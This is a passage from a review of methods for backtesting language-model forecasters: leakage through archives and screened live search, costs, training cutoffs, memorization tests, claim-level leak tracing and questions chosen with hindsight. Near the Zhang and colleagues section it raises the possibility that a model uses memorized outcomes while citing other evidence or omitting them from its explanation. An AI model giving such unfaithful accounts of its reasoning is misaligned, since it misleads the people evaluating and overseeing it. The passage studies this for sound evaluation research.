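Ye, Dineen and colleagues report that, for Hindcast, access to Reddit raised accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points on strongly covered markets and barely changed it on uncovered ones. They also state that the test keeps only strongly covered markets, so it's unclear where the uncovered ones came from.

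Forecast-Dojo uses outcomes to filter events before its evidence check, although the check itself does not use them. The filter drops events in which the market gave the actual result a probability of about 95% or more on average, but it can keep events in which the market gave 95% to the wrong result. This makes the market look less accurate, because it removes some of the market's best forecasts and none of its worst. Another rule in the same step makes the market look more accurate by dropping events in which the price moved little overall and did not drift clearly towards the right answer.

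Together, these rules removed 45 of 423 evaluation events. If the market had nearly all of them right, its average score on the full 423 would be about a tenth better than on the 378 that remained. The models would probably have done well on such easy events too, so it is hard to predict how removing them affected the models' deficit to the market.

A builder can avoid most of these problems by keeping the thinly covered questions and reporting them separately. The builder should measure coverage using only documents from before the as-of date, without considering the outcome.

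### Screening live search with a language model

A cheap alternative to building a corpus is to screen today's search results, as OracleProto does. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a backtest of this kind on ForecastBench questions. His agent searches with Brave and its date limit. Goel and colleagues gave up on that limit after it let the Olympic medallists through, and built a local corpus instead. Murphy kept the service and added three safeguards:

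- Gemini 3 Flash reads each result and removes it if the text contains information from after the cutoff.
- The tools for data series, such as share prices, return only observations up to the cutoff.
- The program blocks web addresses that appear in the question or its rules, because those pages may show the outcome.

Murphy then had another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, check 2,272 search results from one of the two question rounds:

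| Grok's verdict | Screening kept the result | Screening dropped the result |
|---|---|---|
| No later information | 1,354 | 577 |
| Later information | 21 | 320 |

By Grok's count, 15% of the results that passed the date limit contained later information, and the screening caught 94% of those. Of the results that reached the forecaster, 1.5% still contained later information, close to the 1.37% found in OracleProto's check.

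The screening also dropped 30% of the clean results, nearly two for every leak it caught. In one case, it removed a page about typical June weather in Dijon because the page mentioned June 2025. General background pages often mention later dates, so the lost pages are probably not a random sample.

Grok also makes mistakes, and no person checked its verdicts. It flagged a page about the conflict in Ethiopia because the page had a link titled "Ethiopia situation update (30 April 2025)", dated three days after the cutoff. Murphy counts this as an error because the page's own text contained nothing from after the cutoff. The title is harmless, but it got onto the page the same way as the snippets about missile launches in the audit by El Lahib and colleagues.

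Of the 76 questions on which the agent searched the web, 14 had at least one flagged result. If leaks improved the score on those 14 by 0.134, as they did in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, the average over all 76 would look about 0.025 better than it should. This is a rough upper estimate, and the true effect is probably much smaller, since every question in that experiment had a page that stated the answer. Murphy did not measure how much the dropped pages worsened the score, so it's unclear which error was larger.

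When a page's age is uncertain, a backtest must risk either leaking later information or withholding legitimate evidence. Wang and colleagues report that the system in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) lets such pages through, and that in one case an undated post with a price from another day misled the forecaster. Wang and colleagues' own reviewer withholds these pages without replacing them, so the forecaster loses some legitimate evidence. To limit the loss, they take at least half of every list of results from their dated archive, which needs no screening.

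### What it costs to build and run a backtest

There seems to be no published budget for building a large forecasting corpus, and papers often don't report even the cost of running the models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers in which none of the eight about agents reported that cost. The costs of a corpus like Forecast-Dojo's therefore have to be estimated roughly.

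Common Crawl has already paid to crawl the news, so a builder who uses CC-News only has to download and process the files, while FutureSearch has to pay for its own crawls. If each of the 7,163 CC-News files that Ye and colleagues used is about a gigabyte, the download is roughly 7 terabytes.

**Storage.** Forecast-Dojo represents each of its 18.8 million articles by 4,096 numbers. At four bytes per number, these take up

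18.8 million × 4,096 × 4 bytes ≈ 308 gigabytes

At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the embeddings costs about $6 a month. Searching them quickly costs more, because the computer has to hold most of them in memory. Using two bytes per number instead of four would halve the size with a small loss of precision. A word-counting search such as BM25 needs no embeddings.

Embedding the corpus would cost roughly $600. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the corpus requires about 2 × 10²⁰ operations if an average article has 700 tokens. A data-centre chip performing 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in about 200 hours, at $3 an hour. The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower, but it is unlikely to be the largest item in the budget.

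Running GPT-5.5 in Forecast-Dojo cost $5.85 per forecast, according to Ye and colleagues. At that price, the full test of 3,188 forecasts costs about $18,600, roughly 30 times the estimated cost of embedding the corpus. Letting the model carry a notebook from one date to the next reduced the cost to $3.90 per forecast, or about $12,400 in total, without clearly changing accuracy.

Murphy reports a much lower cost for screened live search. One evaluation of 400 questions, with five attempts at each, costs about $250 in model fees and takes one to three hours. It would cost about $1,000 without the provider's discount for text the model has already processed. His agent takes at most ten steps per attempt, while agents in Forecast-Dojo may make 400 tool calls.

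The four search services in ForecastGym charged between $1 and $16 per 1,000 requests. Serper, the cheapest, led to the worst forecasts, but Parallel at $5 did as well as Exa at $15 and Tavily at $16.

**Licences and legal risk.** Prices for news archives that allow large-scale machine processing are usually negotiated, and none of the forecasting projects described here reports a price. The cost of legal risk is even harder to estimate. Publishers have so far directed their complaints at Common Crawl, but a corpus builder who republishes full articles could also become a target.

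Staff have to write the filters, check dates, inspect suspected leaks and repair gaps, and nobody has published how many hours this takes. For a small team, their time probably costs more than storage and embedding combined.

Collecting evidence in advance also requires waiting for events to happen. Five of ForecastGym's 150 questions were still unresolved when Tao and colleagues published their results. A news archive avoids this wait. Wang and colleagues had already run their question-writing program for an earlier date, 1 March 2026, and obtained 532 questions. Under any design, the events must still happen after the tested model's training ends, so a developer cannot test a new model on that day.

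### Which design suits which purpose

| Design | Timestamps | Coverage | Control of ranking | Main cost | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News archive filtered by capture time | Strong | News, plus old Wikipedia revisions | Full with word search | Staff time and computing | Any date the crawl covers |
| News archive filtered by stated date | Mixed | News | Good, if the embedding model is old enough | Staff time and computing | Any date the crawl covers |
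| Wayback Machine captures | Strong, if the tester checks every file | Broad but patchy | None, since the tester must supply addresses | Staff time | Good after downloading |
| GDELT event records | Good for the date added | Worldwide events, little text | Good if saved on release | Low | Many years |
| Reddit archive | Exact for new posts, uncertain for edits | Public discussion | Good, apart from filtering by votes | Computing | Until the archive ends |
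| Pages crawled for each question, as in Bench to the Future | Strong, if the crawl ran by t0 | Wide for the chosen questions | Weak, because Google ranks live | Crawling and waiting | New crawl for each set |
| Recorded search results, as in ForecastGym | Strong | Only what the fixed queries found | Full | Waiting, plus about $130 per batch | Same evidence every time, new batch for newer models |
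| Live search with a date filter and screening | Weak, with about 1.5% of results still leaking | Wide, but loses many clean pages | None | About $250 per evaluation | Any date, but results change |

Recorded search results are best for comparing how well models judge evidence. A developer who wants to improve how an agent searches needs a news archive filtered by capture time, or pages crawled for each question if the answers depend on sites that a news crawler doesn't visit.

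Training a forecaster takes far more questions than testing one. Forecast-Dojo offers 1,338 training events with 5,325 forecast dates, and OpenForesight has about 52,000 questions. Both depend on stated dates, so a developer who trains on them should leave a wide margin before each outcome. Otherwise, the model may learn to look for leaked answers, which does not help with open questions.

Screened live search suits quick comparisons between two versions of an agent that search similarly, because most of the remaining leaks help both versions about equally. It is a poor way to measure an agent's accuracy or test whether it beats a market, because leaks and missing pages affect the agent's forecasts but not the market's price.

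GDELT records help with questions about how often events happen between countries, and Reddit helps with subjects that get little newspaper coverage. The Wayback Machine is most useful when a question depends on a few pages whose addresses the tester already knows, such as an official register or a company's price list.

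## Leaks that no document archive can close

A perfectly dated archive controls what a forecaster reads during a test, but not what the model learned in training or how the tester chose the questions.

### How a model can know the outcome without searching

Text written after an event often mentions the outcome, so a model trained on that text can learn it even if the benchmark's question never appears in the training data. Zhang and Stadie point to the text written between the as-of date t0 and the model's cutoff, because the later events that shape this text also decide the question. For example, a model asked to forecast a recession in 2023 may have been trained on a 2024 article about house prices that mentions the recession in passing.

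Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) give an example in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If this model is given the headline about the loan in a backtest and asked for a forecast, a correct answer is little evidence of good judgment.

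### Why a frozen question set expires

FutureSim's 330 questions resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026. eWeek's *GPT-5.6 Rumors* (2026), citing OpenAI's documentation, gives GPT-5.5's cutoff as 1 December 2025, so every question resolves after it. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a cutoff of 16 February 2026 for the next model, which is day 47 of the 87-day window. If the questions resolve at an even rate, about 178 resolve by that cutoff and about 152 after it. All 330 resolve before the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists as 30 April.

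Leaks can also affect the 152 later questions. GPT-5.6 Sol should have no information from after the simulation's start on 24 December 2025, but its training data cover nearly eight more weeks. For a question about an election in March, the data may include who dropped out in January. A tester could avoid this by starting the simulation on 17 February and using only the later questions, but with 152 questions instead of 330, the margin of error on the average score would be nearly 50% wider.

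Forecast-Dojo's evaluation events open and close between March and May 2026. They start two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff, but only forecasts made in May would be usable for GPT-6 Astra.

Goel and colleagues plan to keep updating FutureSim's questions and articles for new models. The new questions may be easier or harder, so a new model's result on them can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 24.8% on the old set. Testers have to rerun the older models on the new questions, which they can do only while the developers still offer those models.

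An expired question set is still useful with an old model. A developer comparing two search tools can keep running GPT-5.5 on the original questions, because the model's weights don't change.

### How far to trust a stated cutoff

Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. Developers don't intend these dates as guarantees for forecasting tests. The date may cover only the main training on web text, and developers often train further on newer material, such as users' ratings of answers. Some developers, including Mistral, don't state a cutoff for every model.

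Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it had no record of a meeting. They then told it that its cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, and it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco. This suggests that its training data extended past the stated cutoff, but the model may have guessed the date, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

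The results for Llama-3.3-70B are more reassuring. Gao and colleagues sent it 7,806 queries about share prices on days in 2024, after its stated cutoff of December 2023. The combined probability of "up" and "down" never reached 0.0001, while for 2020 it averaged about 0.88. This drop supports the stated cutoff. But GPT-4o also answered that it didn't know until the prompt was changed, so a model that answers "unknown" may have learned to give that answer about recent dates. Repeating the queries with a false, later cutoff in the instructions would test this.

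The release date is a safer limit, because a model can't have trained on text from after its release. This holds only if the developer doesn't later change the weights or the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues note that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude.AI reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Testers can avoid leaks through the prompt by using the model directly with a system prompt they know.

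Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. A two-month gap would remove more than a third of FutureSim's questions for GPT-5.5 and all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. As developers release models sooner after the cutoff, such a gap ends close to the release date, which ForecastGym's ranking already uses.

Using only questions from after a model's cutoff removes the memory leak, provided the as-of date is also after the cutoff, but it leaves few questions to test on. Gao and colleagues note that the period after a popular model's cutoff is short, which makes small differences hard to detect. The short period also rules out any question that takes years to resolve.

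### Models that stop at a fixed date

Many researchers have tried to keep the older questions and suppress the model's knowledge of what happened. The simplest method is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Gao and colleagues cite experiments by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models still reproduced past economic figures almost exactly, even when told to respect a date limit. Hiding names and dates in the text didn't stop them either, and it removes information that an honest forecaster would use.

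A developer can instead train a model only on old text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces two series of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The 1999 versions learned from about 7 billion tokens of text published before 2000. That is very little for a language model, so the training program went through it about 70 times for ChronoBERT and 10 for ChronoGPT. Training for the later versions added another 65 billion tokens, year by year.

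ChronoBERT matches or beats the original BERT on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, and ChronoGPT beats GPT-2 on a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a sentence. But BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019. ChronoGPT has 1.5 billion parameters (weights), a size He and colleagues chose because it was the best their budget allowed. In Hindcast, a model twice as large scored 0.292 with the Reddit archive, worse than answering 50% every time. A model like ChronoGPT is therefore unlikely to be able to search for and weigh evidence repeatedly, as modern forecasting agents do.

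It can still be useful for narrower tasks. He and colleagues used several models to turn financial headlines into lists of numbers, then trained a simple statistical formula to predict the next day's share prices from those numbers. From 2008 to 2023, trading on predictions based on ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT earned about as much for the risk taken as trading on predictions based on the much larger Llama 3.1. They conclude that knowledge of the future adds little in this task. That is plausible, but the language models don't make the forecasts themselves, so they have less opportunity to recall an outcome than a model that answers a question.

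The yearly versions are also out of date for part of the year. For an as-of date of 1 November 2020, the latest safe version is the one for 2019, which is ten months old. The training text has the same dating problem as a frozen corpus. He et al. filtered it by publication date, so a page rewritten after publication may have introduced newer facts into an older model.

Larger models of this kind are appearing. Gao and colleagues mention one with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, about fourteen times as many as ChronoGPT's full collection contains. Researchers can use such models to test whether a forecasting method would have worked in the past, but measuring how well GPT-6 Astra itself would have done would require OpenAI to retrain it without the recent text.

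### Testing whether forecasts draw on memory

Gao and colleagues turned the Kodak query into a statistical test. For each company and date, they ask the model whether the share price went up or down, without giving it any news, and let it answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They read off the probability of each answer and calculate

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

LAP stands for lookahead propensity. It is close to 1 when the model is sure that it remembers the day and close to 0 when it isn't. In a separate query, the model reads a headline and judges whether the news is good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Gao and colleagues then fit the equation

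return = a × forecast + b × LAP + c × (forecast × LAP) + other terms

The other terms account for differences between companies and between days. If c is positive, the forecasts are more informative on days the model has memorized, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that memorization influenced the forecasts.

They applied the test to 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. A forecast one step higher went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher on days the model didn't remember at all, and 0.30 points higher on days it remembered with certainty. In a second test, the model was given transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predicted their capital spending two quarters later. Here c was also positive, but only just significant.

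The test assumes that LAP measures how strongly the model remembers each outcome, and that the model's forecast equals the one it would make without memory plus a share of the remembered surprise. It also assumes that memory is unrelated to the size of the price movement, which seems doubtful. Newspapers write more about days with large movements, so a model probably remembers them better. A forecaster that uses no memory and gets the direction right 55% of the time would earn an average of 0.1% on days when prices move by 1%, and 1% on days when they move by 10%. It would therefore look ten times better on the more memorable days.

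Gao and colleagues repeated the test on headlines from 2024 as a check, and c was no longer significant. But the model had memorized almost nothing from 2024, so LAP hardly varied, and the test was unlikely to detect a positive c whatever its cause. The check therefore can't rule out the effect of large movements.

Clearer evidence that the model holds such memories is that, on the days it remembered best, its recollections predicted returns even without a headline. It is still uncertain how much of the headline forecasts' apparent skill comes from these memories, which Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, calls the open question. The test can't answer it, because Gao and colleagues claim only to detect whether memory contributes.

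It would also need changes for ordinary forecasting questions, because a question about whether a ceasefire will hold until June already describes the situation, while a share price query contains only a name and a date.

### Tracing leaks claim by claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in the explanation that a model gives with its forecast. Their method has four steps:

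1. A language model splits the explanation into separate factual claims.
2. The program finds the date on which each claim became public, using web searches where necessary, and marks it as leaked if that date is after t0.
3. It runs the forecaster again with different subsets of the claims to see how much each claim moves the forecast.
4. It calculates the leaked share of the total influence.

For the third step, the program estimates each claim's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the forecast when the claim is added, taken over every order in which the claims could appear. Twenty claims have more than a million subsets, so the program runs a sample. Write φᵢ for the influence of claim i, and let ℓᵢ be 1 if the claim leaked and 0 if not. The final measure is

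leaked share = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

If three claims have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the second leaked, the leaked share is 30%.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,942 Autocast questions that resolved before all the models' cutoffs and 827 ForecastBench questions that resolved after them. The table gives the leaked share, with the older questions first.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
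|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% / 0.6% | 2.7% / 0.5% | 1.0% / 0.2% |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% / 0.5% | 1.7% / 0.4% | 0.8% / 0.2% |
| Web search with a date filter | 13.1% / 16.7% | 8.9% / 17.0% | 4.7% / 18.5% |
| Filtered search with checks on every claim | 1.8% / 3.7% | 1.0% / 2.7% | 0.8% / 4.2% |

Without search, the leaked share is close to zero on the newer questions, whose outcomes the models could not know. This suggests the method raises few false alarms. The share is five to nine times higher on the older questions, so telling a model to respect the date does not fully work. With web search, the leaks on the newer questions must come from the retrieved pages, and they are much larger than the leaks from memory on the older questions.

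All these figures depend on the explanation accurately describing how the model reached its forecast. A model that has memorized an election result can raise its probability for the winner and cite an old poll as the reason, and every claim in that explanation would pass the check.

The scores give some reason to worry about this. When Qwen3.5-35B reviewed its own answers, the leaked share fell by more than two thirds, but its Brier score on the older questions hardly changed, going from 0.195 to 0.201. Kimi-K2.5's score stayed at 0.132. Perhaps the leaked claims had little effect on the forecasts, or perhaps the models stopped mentioning what they remembered but went on using it. The leaked share doesn't show which explanation is right.

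TimeSPEC, the set-up in the last row of the table, has the same weakness. It checks every claim in a draft, searches again to replace the leaked ones, and gives only the approved claims to the model that makes the final forecast. That model can still draw on unchecked knowledge stored in its weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that the procedure keeps such knowledge out, but it does so only for the text the model is given. TimeSPEC does seem effective against leaks from retrieved pages, since it cuts the leaked share by more than three quarters on the newer questions.

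### Correcting the score

Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff doesn't work as a measure of the memory leak. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score. A model's training data is more informative about events shortly after the cutoff than about events a year later, so its scores can fall over time even without a leak.

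Comparing a model's performance before and after its training cutoff can also miss leakage. In Gao and colleagues' data, Llama's headline forecasts were more strongly related to returns in 2024 than in the years its training data covered. That comparison alone would have indicated no leakage, although the other evidence suggests that Llama had memorized many of the earlier outcomes.

Adding more questions to a backtest doesn't help measure the leak. If a model scores 0.14 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, its score for the earlier period without leakage might be 0.14, in which case nothing leaked, or 0.20, or something worse. Zhang and Stadie prove that measuring the leak requires information from outside the backtest, and they offer two ways of supplying it.

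One test for leaks compares a model's Brier scores on questions that resolved just before and just after its training cutoff. The model's background knowledge should become outdated gradually, but its training data can contain outcomes only up to the cutoff, so a sudden jump in the score at that date suggests a leak. The test works only if the stated cutoff is about right, and it measures the leak only for questions that resolved shortly before that date.

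The other uses a second model that trained on none of the outcomes. The amount of leakage B is the difference between the two models' changes:

B = (tested model's change) − (clean model's change)

adjusted Brier score = measured score + B

If the tested model's score worsens from 0.14 to 0.20 and the clean model's from 0.19 to 0.23, the leak is 0.06 minus 0.04, or 0.02, and the adjusted score for the earlier questions is 0.16. The clean model doesn't have to be as good as the tested model, but a question's age must affect its forecasts in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model, the estimated leak for one model rose to 0.055. When they used the better-matched GPT-5 instead, they found no significant leak.

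They checked the methods by creating a deliberate leak. They trained two copies of the same Qwen model on 95 million tokens, which included invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. The training text was the same for both copies, except that the articles stated the outcomes for the first and had them removed for the second. A single article per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

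The jump method detected the planted leak but overstated it, giving 0.052 when the true average was 0.024. Most of the articles reported that an event had not happened, so the first copy learned to favour "no". This made its forecasts after the cutoff worse and the jump larger.

Zhang and Stadie then examined current models and found one clear signal, in GPT-5.5. They compared its forecasts on past questions with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made live on ForecastBench, and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. The exact size is uncertain, because only 60 questions came before the cutoff and jumps at dates with no cutoff reached 0.048. If the method overstated this leak as much as it overstated the planted one, the true figure would be about 0.036. A comparison with models from other companies gave 0.034, which was not significant. The jump also gives some support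 to OpenAI's stated cutoff date, since it appears there.

The other models showed no significant leak, but the smallest leaks the tests could reliably detect ranged from about 0.05 to 0.11. The best model trailed superforecasters by 0.02 in autumn 2025, so an undetected leak could easily be larger than the difference a tester wants to measure. An adjusted score can reveal a badly inflated result, but it is too imprecise to rank forecasters with similar scores.

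### Questions chosen with hindsight

A tester who keeps only resolved questions can give away answers, as in the example of Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday. One question in a real dataset, by Halawi and colleagues, was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Nobody can confirm a "no" until 2036, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be "yes".

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and others, separate from ForecastGym, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew the date of the test. If such questions make up 10% of a dataset, a forecaster that uses the pattern to score 0 on them instead of 0.20 improves its overall score by 0.02.

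Their remedy is to keep a question only if the tester could verify every possible answer by the time of the test. In practice, this means choosing questions whose deadlines have passed. For a test in May 2026, a question about whether something will happen by 31 March is safe, but one with a December deadline is not, even if the event has already happened. Prediction markets need the same care because they may close early when an event occurs. Ye and colleagues include only events that opened and closed within a fixed period. If they used the actual closing dates, Forecast-Dojo may include some markets that closed early with a "yes" but leave out comparable ones that were still open and would end in a "no".

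The rule reduces the number of questions, and it can't restore questions that nobody wrote. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster about the company's third-quarter 2025 revenue, and the correct answer would have been zero. Someone who writes questions from the news of late 2025 is unlikely to include that question, because newspapers have stopped writing about the company, so the companies in the test are mostly ones that survived.

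This can change which forecaster scores best. Suppose 10 of 100 companies shut down within the year. One forecaster gives every company a 90% chance of surviving, and another gives every company 98%.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 100 companies | Brier score, 90 survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every company | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 98% for every company | 0.096 | 0.0004 |

The first forecaster is right about the risk and scores better on the full list of questions, but the overconfident forecaster scores better in a backtest whose questions were written from later news.

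Questions written from news articles are especially likely to leak their answers because news mostly reports things that happened. Paleka and colleagues quote one that asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so a reader can guess from the question that the answer is yes. They estimate that more than 90% of the questions in that dataset are similarly specific, though they call this judgment subjective. Simple programs could answer over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly. Adding altered versions with the opposite answer helps balance the yes and no answers, but the questions remain oddly specific.

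FutureSim's questions also come from later news, but they ask for a name or a short answer, so a forecaster can't score well by always answering yes. The best agent's accuracy of 25% shows that the wording rarely gives away the whole answer, but it may still reveal that something happened. For example, a question about who will be appointed to a post probably comes from an article that reports an appointment. Goel and colleagues observe that DeepSeek V4 Pro often predicted outcomes such as "no new appointment" and lost points for it. On a live question that answer would sometimes be right, so the test may penalise a reasonable forecast.

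A frozen corpus partly solves this, because the builder can limit the question writer to articles from before t0 and look up the answers afterwards. If a language model writes the questions, its training data must also end by t0, or it may write about later events it was trained on.

Questions people wrote for live markets and tournaments avoid this problem, but the tester can reintroduce hindsight by choosing among them. Hindcast's filter, for example, kept markets where Reddit had supported the winning side.

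### The case for testing only on open questions

A live test removes all these leaks because the outcomes don't exist yet, so models can't remember them and testers can't use them to choose the questions. It also protects against leaks that nobody has thought of, which no audit of a backtest can do.

Ye and colleagues reply that live tests produce outcomes only when questions resolve, which makes it impractical to train a model on them. A tester also cannot recreate a past situation for a model that comes out later. Two models released six months apart face the same open questions with the same evidence only if the older one is run again alongside the newer.

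Goel and colleagues add that replaying events lets a researcher change one thing at a time. They ran GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that accuracy rose with effort up to the second-highest level. A live test could also have compared the five levels, but they would have had to choose the levels in advance, run them all at the same time and wait three months. To test a sixth variant suggested by the results, they would have had to start again with new questions.

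Live tests also have weaknesses. A forecaster may copy the current market price and appear as skilled as the traders. Luck matters more when many questions depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster that treats a close presidential election as decided and bases all its political forecasts on that guess. It fails badly half the time, but otherwise it may beat a forecaster that stated the true uncertainty. Backtests have the same problem, but a tester can at least add questions from other periods.

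Live forecasts can also make later backtests more reliable. Zhang and Stadie could look for a leak in GPT-5.5 because ForecastBench had kept the live forecasts of older OpenAI models, which are free of memory leaks. A developer who stores live forecasts from each new model can use them to check later models in the same way.
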